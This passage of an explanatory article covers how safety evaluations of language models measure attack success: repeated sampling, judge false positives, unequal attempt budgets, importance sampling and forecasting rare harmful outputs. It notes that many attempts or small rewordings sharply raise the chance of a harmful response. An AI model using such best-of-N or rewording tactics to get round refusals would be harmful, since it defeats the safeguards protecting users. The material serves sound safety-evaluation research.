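|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
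| 100 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 63.2% |

A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish these models, however many prompts it includes. Applying the formula to the average probability would give all three the result in the last column, which is the highest rate possible for that average.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 313 harmful requests without using any attack. They first took one response to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word, and then drew 10,000 random responses to each.

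| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response | Requests with at least one, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first test but differ by 10 points in the second. Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than either in the first test, but in the second it gives harmful responses to far fewer requests.

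Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 responses for 39.5% of requests. With 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 7,400 would by itself produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. If its error rate had been the same for every request, the judge would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests at any rate above about one in 50,000. At one in 50,000, false positives would account for at most about 18 of the 74 points for Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may make more errors on one model than on another, so this is only a rough check. A person could settle much of the question by reading one flagged response for each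 of the roughly 230 Llama requests.

Nguyen and colleagues did a small check of this kind. They sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. None had succeeded in a single attempt, but after 100 attempts the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of the three judges was used. One author reviewed the results by hand and judged that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. This review was informal, but it suggests that the 50% figure is roughly right and the 100% figure is much too high.

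Comparing attacks can be meaningless when they are given different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The study used the best of 392 responses per request for the new attack, but a single response for the older one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 responses will succeed 98% of the time.

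Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of responses allowed per request could reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack allowed up to 25 responses succeeded on 64% of requests, while another allowed only one succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. This change also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

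An attack's success rate also depends on its other settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that researchers should report how much the rate varies between settings, and on how many inputs at least one version of the attack succeeds. The second proposal resembles using an ensemble of attacks on images.

If the evaluator only wants the average success rate of a single attempt, extra prompts help more than extra attempts at each prompt. Suppose the average is 20% and the success probabilities of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.0 points with one attempt each and 3.1 points with ten. Using 1,000 prompts once each also takes 1,000 responses, but the standard error is 1.3 points.

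### Forecasting rare failures

A model in public use may receive far more prompts than any test can include. If it receives a million prompts a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, it will produce one such response a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days. By the rule of three, a test would need about three million responses with no failures to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence.

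Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed with importance sampling. They draw responses from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful text more often. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimate = average of h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge considers response x harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original and modified models. Suppose 20% of the modified model's responses are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original model is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the modified model would contain about 100 harmful ones, whereas 500 from the original would probably contain none. Angell and colleagues report that the method matches ordinary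 sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's weights, and errors by the judge still affect the estimate.

A developer also needs to know about prompts that aren't in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful output for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then used the results to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from the same source. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

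Their method relies on a pattern among the most dangerous prompts. When probabilities are written as powers of ten, the exponent of the highest one tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, for 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate the factor by taking logarithms twice and then fitting a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

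The forecasts were useful but sometimes far off. They were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, while the new method did so 34% of the time.

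Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling full responses. A model can express the same information in many ways, so the true probability of a harmful response is higher. In a smaller test with full responses, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

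Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast on 7,725 prompts, made by rewording 309 requests 25 times each. They used 30% of the prompts to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request almost certainly appeared in both parts. Predicting the risk of new requests would be a harder test.

### Where the comparison with images fails

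Language models have no agreed equivalent of the perturbation budget, so their robustness has no single true value for an attack to approach. Counting changed words wouldn't give a natural limit, because one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A small change in wording can also have a large effect. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

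The number of attempts has no natural limit either. Softmax gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all of them would eventually produce any text, and the attack success rate would be 100% with unlimited attempts. Many systems exclude the least likely words, which may make some responses impossible, but a success rate still means little without the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the rate changes with that number. They also note that two attacks with equal numbers of responses can require very different amounts of computation.

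The prompts in most safety tests are not a random sample. Huang and colleagues chose and rewrote 200 questions from a pool of 1,823. For their main set of 180, they kept only topics on which all the tested models refuse to answer without an attack. This is a reasonable way to test attacks, but the resulting rate doesn't describe harmful requests in general. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from a list with duplicates and near-duplicates removed, but three still concern breaking into government databases. Similar requests, like near-duplicate images, make the real margin of error wider than the formula gives.

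Some test prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from an earlier benchmark. The reported success rates on these prompts were above 80% for two GPT models. The researchers judged that answering one prompt would clearly break the developer's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

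Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from a model's past use or from a small trial release. That could provide a nearly random sample of ordinary requests, but it would work less well for deliberate attacks, because attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.
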